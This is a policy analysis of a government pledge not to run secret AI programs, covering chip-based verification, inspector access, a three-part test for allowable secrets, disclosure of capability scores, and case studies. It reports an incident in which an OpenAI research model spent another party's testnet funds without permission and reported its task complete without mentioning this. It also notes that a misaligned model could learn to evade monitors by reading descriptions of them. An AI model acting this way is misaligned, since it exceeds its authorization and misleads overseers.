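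A neutral organization, rather than a rival's inspectors, could examine everything and report only whether the state had kept its promise. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to believe the organization was impartial and that no spy had infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, so nominal neutrality offers limited protection.

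Some devices would go further and stop a chip from running unapproved work. That could catch a breach even at an undeclared site, but it would also give outsiders a way to shut down a country's AI systems. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. A state that only wants to show it has no secret program could refuse these devices and accept ones that only report.

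Declaring the chips' locations also carries a military risk, because a rival could use the list to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### What inspectors could use first

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a state could open its sites to chip counts, cameras and interviews within about a year. It could also use existing equipment to limit the links between chips. These measures would let outsiders determine how large a declared program was, and they need not expose weights or methods.

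Checking the models themselves would take longer to set up. One design puts a secure processor and an AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought a basic version, which only confirmed a chip's location, might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. New AI chips with better built-in security would take at least two years, and more than a year after that to make up a large share of the chips in use. Replacing all the chips at once would cost $120 billion, assuming 4 million chips at $30,000 each.

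Funding for the research was scarce when Baker and colleagues wrote. They found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and another $2 million to $10 million that funders expected to give to a wider group of projects.

Until such hardware is ready, a government that wants outsiders to check its models has to give human inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart regard this access as a substitute for the technology, since an inspector who can read the code does not need a special chip to learn what it does. This kind of access is also the riskiest for a state with valuable methods to give.

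## Which secrets fit a pledge of no secret programs

Inspectors can only check what a state has agreed to declare, so a non-secrecy pledge has to say what the declaration must contain. Otherwise, a government could announce "a program to study AI", publish nothing more for ten years and claim to have kept its word. But no state with a valuable model would sign a pledge that required it to publish everything.

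### A three-part test

The following test is this reference's own proposal. A secret fits the pledge if it meets all three conditions:

1. Other people can still know that the program exists, who runs it, what it is for, and roughly how large and capable it is.
2. Disclosure would help someone copy, steal or sabotage the system.
3. Someone outside the program's chain of command can check what the state withholds.

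Each condition prevents a different abuse. Under the first condition alone, an agency that had published the basic facts could hide a failed safety test to avoid embarrassment. Under the second alone, a state could hide the whole program, because rivals make fewer attempts to steal from a program they have never heard of. Without the third, officials could call anything a security risk and nobody could dispute it.

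The outside checker could be a legislative committee, a court or an inspectorate whose members the program's leaders cannot dismiss. A rival government has little reason to trust any of these, so a pledge meant to reassure rivals also needs foreign or neutral inspectors.

The test covers facts about the program, not everything its models produce. If a model writes instructions for making a pathogen, the state should keep them secret even if they wouldn't help anyone steal the model. The same goes for war plans drawn up with a model's help.

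| Item | What the state may withhold | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All of them | That the model exists |
| Methods | Details, for a limited time | Any change that makes models harder to monitor |
| Training data | The data and the exact mix | Broad categories |
| Security arrangements | Nearly everything | That outsiders have tested them |
| Site locations | Addresses of small sites | Number of sites, and the general location of large ones |
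| Total compute | Exact figures | A range |
| Budget | Individual contracts and purchases | Yearly total |
| Sponsor | Nothing | Every government body that funds, directs or shields the work |
| Military uses | Targets, plans and detailed performance | Categories of use |
| Capability level | Technical details; overall results for up to 90 days | Results in each important field |
| AI used to automate AI research | How the work is organized | How much of the research AI does, and how much people review |
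| Safety cases | Passages that expose methods or safeguards | The main argument, the evidence in summary and the reviewers' conclusions |
| Serious incidents | Details of flaws not yet repaired | What happened, when, and what harm it did |
| Staff names | All but the leaders' | Rough number of staff, and of people with access to the best models |

Hardly anyone would publish the weights, and a pledge of no secret programs would be pointless if it let the state hide its sponsorship. It is harder to decide whether the program's size, location, uses, abilities and failures may stay secret.

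### Size and place

A government could report its computing power as a range, such as 100,000 to 200,000 advanced chips. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so that range covers about five months of growth. A range from 100,000 to a million chips would cover about 17 months and be too vague to show whether a program is ahead of its rivals or well behind them.

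A laboratory could cheat even within the narrower range. If it used 105,000 chips openly, it could run another 90,000 in secret and its published range would still be true, so inspectors need the exact total.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider similar choices for private companies. They want developers to report what share of their internal computing goes to models used for their own research and engineering. Because this share could reveal a company's strategy, they suggest publishing only normalized or summary figures and giving the details to regulators or trusted reviewers. They also ask for the approximate number and seniority of staff who can use the models, but not their names.

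Whether to keep locations secret is harder to decide. A saboteur needs a site's address, and citizens can judge the program's size without it. But neighbors, the power company and foreign governments with satellites will all notice a very large data center. Keeping its general location secret would mainly inconvenience people with lawful questions, such as residents worried about their electricity supply, so the state should publish that location. Secrecy might, however, protect a small site that runs a copy of the finished model, and the state could disclose that site's address only to inspectors.

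A complete list of sites would be useful to an attacker if it leaked from the inspectors. One way to reduce this risk uses the same kind of hash that can show whether two models are identical:

1. The state writes down each site's address and adds a long random number to it.
2. It calculates a hash of each entry and publishes the hashes. The random number stops people from hashing every likely address until one matches.
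3. If inspectors become suspicious of a building, the state shows them its address and random number. They calculate the hash and see whether it is on the published list.
4. If the building contains AI chips and the state cannot produce a match, the site was undeclared.

Arms control researchers have proposed similar schemes for nuclear declarations. A dishonest state could pad the list with ordinary buildings to have an entry ready for a future hidden site. Inspectors could discourage this by opening a random sample of entries. If a fifth of the entries were decoys, a sample of ten would have about an 89% chance of including at least one. The scheme does not help anyone find a hidden site.

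### Military uses

A government could declare what its program is for by naming categories of use, such as intelligence analysis, cyber defense, cyberattack, weapons design, control of weapons and domestic surveillance. These would be more useful than "national security", which reveals almost nothing. The state could still withhold its targets, its plans and how well the system performs in the field.

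Military planners would object that disclosing even a program's category reveals something useful to rivals. A rival that learns of a program for cyberattacks, for example, may fix its software sooner. That loss of surprise is a real military disadvantage, but it doesn't help the rival copy, steal or sabotage the model, so it is not a reason for secrecy under the test. A state that cannot accept this disadvantage should not make the pledge.

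A developer can disclose a dangerous ability in general terms. For example, Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. A state could make a similar statement without listing the flaws.

The declared purpose also has to stay up to date. The AI Futures Project expects officials to find many uses for an AGI once they have one: the military would want help winning the next war, the government would want to counter foreign propaganda, and the project's own security team would want to know which employees might be leaking. A state should therefore have to declare each new category of use when it begins. Officials would have the strongest political reasons to hide surveillance of their own citizens, and disclosing that use would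 do little to help anyone steal the weights.

### How long a capability can stay secret

Capability level is the most difficult item because there are good reasons both to keep it secret and to disclose it. When a state announces a new ability, rivals learn that they can reach it too, as they learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built. But a program's abilities are also what rivals and citizens most need to know about. A declaration that left them out would be as vague as a state's admission that it has "some weapons".

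*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on Redwood Research's blog, gives dates that allow a rough check of Kokotajlo's guess that three to nine months pass between developing an ability and announcing it.

| Model | Start of the gap | End of the gap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finishes the first stage of training | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early version exists | Public release | About 10 months |
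| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff begin using it | Anthropic publishes test results | 6 weeks |

The first two gaps end with a release and the third with published results, so the table does not show that the delay has shrunk. Buck guesses that an employee's private information is about as useful as knowing now what a well-connected outsider will know in 2.5 months. He informally asked company staff, and their median answer was similar. Buck and Anders think competition now makes companies release models quickly, but that a company with a solid lead could wait much longer.

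There are already signs of this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some colleagues wanted to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but it suggests that release dates will become a poor guide to what developers can do.

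Developers can announce a model's abilities without releasing the model. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, though the company did not plan to release it for months. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. A state could likewise report what its best model can do without letting anyone outside the program use it.

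### A published score for an unreleased model

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of ability that developers usually treat as a trade secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on November 22 that included a score of 0.732 for an unreleased model, according to *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

The score is called log-perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text or code that it did not see in training:

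**Log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)**

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, which researchers normally use, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. At 0.732, the probability is about 48%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

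The disclosure suggests that a state could publish a summary of its best model's ability without revealing how the model was made. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Microsoft soon published a score of 0.819 for its own model, using OpenAI's test data. The two companies' scores are comparable because their models also divide text into tokens in the same way. To compare their scores, other developers would need a common test set and a unit that does not depend on how each model divides text into tokens.

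One score is not enough, however, because it covers only the first stage of training, before the developer teaches the model to reason at length or carry out tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A state that published only this score could hide nearly all the progress it made in later training.

Outsiders also could not easily predict a model's abilities from an old score. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76. Pachocki said it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. The pledge should therefore require results on a fixed set of tests in fields such as cyberattack, biology, deception and AI research.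 Letting officials choose the tests would be risky even if they were honest, because developers have often failed to foresee which abilities would matter.

### The limit on delay

A delay gives the program time to check its results and strengthen its security, and slows rivals who would copy the idea. As with methods, the delay stops being useful once a rival can do the same thing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. These figures can understate a leader's advantage because they exclude models that nobody outside the company has tested.

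The delay also adds to the time between reports:

**Age of the oldest unreported result = delay + time between reports**

A program that reports every three months, with a six-month delay, could keep a new ability from the public for almost nine months. That is longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models, so a rival could sometimes reach the same ability before learning that the program already had it.

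A reasonable limit would be 90 days from the first time staff use a model for real work, with a confidential report to the outside checkers within days. Ninety days is shorter than the smallest gap Epoch AI found between the two countries. It also matches the schedule Charnock and colleagues propose, under which developers would report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever came first. California and New York already require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. The 90-day figure is a judgment based on the pace of progress up to 2026 and does not follow from the test.

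The limit would need to be shorter if AI sped up research. If progress became four times as fast, a state could conceal as much improvement in 90 days as it once could in a year. Requiring a report after any significant jump in ability would deal with this, provided someone outside the program could test for such jumps.

Other laws may also hinder disclosure. thezvi suggests that Anthropic might be unable to publish its own scores until mid-December 2026, because American securities law restricts companies that have just sold shares to the public. A state that relied on private developers would need to make an exception for the reports its pledge required.

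### AI that does AI research

A program in which AI systems do most of the research could improve very quickly, so rivals and citizens have good reason to want to know how far this has gone. But the details are also valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to describe the work without explaining how the developer organizes it. For example, a developer could say whether its models usually work for minutes, hours or days without human direction, and what share of the changes to its training system a human expert reviews.

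OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly did this in November by reporting how much the company's researchers used AI agents compared with the cost of human labor, how the researchers spent their time, and how many experiments they ran. A state could publish similar totals. But a government could truthfully say that people review 90% of changes even if they approve most without reading them, so the checkers would need to watch some reviews.

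Publishing these figures could also worsen a race. Charnock and colleagues warn that if competitors saw a developer move computing power to its own AI research, they might feel they had to do the same. This is a reason to publish totals in broad ranges. But hiding the change would leave rivals to guess, and a government that fears the worst may speed up anyway.

### Safety cases and incidents

To decide what to remove from a safety case, a state could use Charnock and colleagues' distinction between training methods and safeguards. Descriptions of how a developer trains a model to behave well seldom reveal a specific weakness, though the state might have to remove a valuable training method. Descriptions of safeguards, such as the monitors that catch forbidden actions, can show an attacker how to avoid them, and a misaligned model could learn to evade a monitor by reading about it. The state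 could therefore publish the main argument and let checkers test the monitors in private.

Incidents need to be reported sooner than ordinary results. According to Charnock and colleagues, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two to 15 days, depending on severity.

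A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident does not limit how long discovery takes. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model spent funds from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on a test network without permission. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI discovered this on September 25 and described it in a report in mid-October. The model had reported that it completed its task but had not mentioned the wallet. The case was minor because the tokens had no real-world value, but 91 of the roughly 111 days between the incident and the report passed before OpenAI noticed it.

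A program with poor monitoring could thus meet every deadline and still report serious incidents months after they happened. The pledge should require the state to publish both dates to show how long each incident went unnoticed. The program could withhold details that would help someone exploit a flaw until it had fixed the flaw, but the checkers should set a final date for publishing them so that the program couldn't keep the incident secret by delaying the repair.

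### A declared laboratory with a hidden wing

Suppose a government announces an AI laboratory, publishes its budget and test results, and invites inspectors. A small team in a separate wing trains a stronger model that appears in none of the reports. This breaks the pledge even though the public knows the laboratory exists, because the published figures understate the program's size and capability. Nobody outside the chain of command can check the team's work, either.

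The state could keep its strongest model to itself without breaking the pledge. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected companies to train a powerful model, keep it internal and sell cheaper models distilled from it. A state program could do the same if it reported the powerful model's abilities and chips. The wing could also keep its address and methods secret, as long as the checkers could enter.

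Existing disclosure rules would often miss a hidden part of a declared program. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that most duties to disclose apply only when a developer releases a system to outsiders. American drug companies, by contrast, have to give regulators their plans and results before and during human trials. A pledge would likewise need to apply early, from the start of training or internal use, because a state that wants to hide a model has no reason to release it.

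### A declared program that reports six months late

A second government acknowledges its program, names its sponsor and publishes accurate test results, but always six months after it obtains them, and it discloses the delay. This is a much less serious offense than hiding a laboratory, because nobody is deceived about whether the program exists or how old the results are.

It would still break the pledge at the pace of progress seen in 2026. Readers could try to estimate current ability by extending the trend, but this would fail when an ability appeared suddenly, as OpenAI's mathematical results did. The public would then lack even a rough idea of how capable the program was. Showing the results to domestic checkers immediately would meet the third condition but not the first.

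The government could fix this without giving up much security. It could publish a general finding within 90 days, for example that its model can now find serious software flaws without help, and wait the full six months to release detailed scores. The acceptable delay also depends on how fast the field is moving. If progress slowed so much that six months made little difference, the original schedule could fit the pledge.

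### A private company with an undisclosed state contract

A third government runs no laboratory but has a secret contract with an AI company. Whether the contract breaks the pledge depends on what the government buys. If officials use the company's ordinary chatbot to summarize documents, the state is a customer and has no AI program to declare. If the government pays the company to train a more capable model, or tells it what abilities to build, the company is running a state-backed program with a hidden sponsor, which breaks the pledge. The public may know the company well but not know who directs its work or why.

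The AI Futures Project cites Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage, as a recent example of a secret project. The Pentagon had spoken publicly about Maven in 2017, but Google's role became widely known only in 2018, when employees protested against it. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Maven would probably not have broken a pledge of no secret programs, because it applied AI to images and did not develop a frontier model. But it shows that the government can announce a project without the people doing the work, or their company's customers, knowing about the connection.

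The pledge also has to cover support that involves no contract. A president who protected a company's secret AGI project from whistleblowers, as Kokotajlo fears, would be supporting it even if the government paid nothing. Government investment through funds and partnerships, such as the state's stakes in Moonshot, raises a similar problem. A small passive investment should not turn a company into a state program, but government investors who can choose the company's research goals should count as sponsors.

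In each of these arrangements the government made the promise, so it has to make the disclosure. It should not be able to avoid this by writing a confidentiality clause into the contract and then saying the company is not allowed to talk.

### Whether the permitted secrets could hide a breach

Critics of the pledge can argue that a dishonest state could make it and still hide part of its program. The public would see a range for computing power, a summary of the safety case and a few test scores. A state hiding part of its program could publish the same documents as an honest one, and its guards and sealed rooms would look just as normal. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with company reports, since outsiders without access to the models cannot easily tell whether a developer has understated the models' abilities.

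This objection holds for a pledge that relies only on published reports. Most of the protection against cheating has to come from checkers who can see the exact number of chips, choose which machines to examine and run their own tests. If the government appoints only loyal checkers or keeps them out of certain rooms, the third condition is not met, whatever the government publishes. The checkers should therefore be able to announce that they were refused access, without revealing what they asked to see.

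Published claims about a program's abilities still make cheating harder. Without them, an employee may not know whether a secret model breaks any promise. If the government has stated that its best model cannot do a given task, an employee who has watched another of its models do it can report a specific false statement, which makes a confidential complaint easier to investigate. Published claims would do little against a small, loyal group, which might be able to keep its secret for years.

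### Whether the required disclosures could guide an attack

Security officials can make the opposite objection, that each disclosure may be harmless on its own but a spy can combine them. Suppose a program reports a large jump in ability while its reported range for computing power stays the same. A rival would conclude that the gain probably came from a new method, and would tell its spies to look for the method instead of the weights. If the report also shows that AI now does most of the research, the rival knows it may have only months left to catch up.

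The state can reduce this risk by publishing on fixed dates, so that the timing of a report reveals nothing, and by having someone check what a rival could infer from all the figures together. It cannot remove the risk, because if citizens can learn from a report that the program has become much more capable, so can a foreign intelligence service.

Sabotage is the more serious concern. A thief who learns of a breakthrough still has to get past the defenses, but a saboteur may only need to cut the power at the right moment. If the outside checkers saw evidence of a planned attack, the pledge could let them approve a postponement, perhaps 30 days at a time and no more than 90 days in all, which they would have to disclose afterwards. An unlimited exception would make the pledge useless, because the government could always say that rivals were hostile.

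Even with that exception, a state would have the strongest reason to break its promise when its systems were about to take over AI research. A rival could attack whether the state disclosed this or the rival discovered it. The two governments could lower this risk by agreeing beforehand on what each would tell the other when it reached that point and which inspectors would confirm it.
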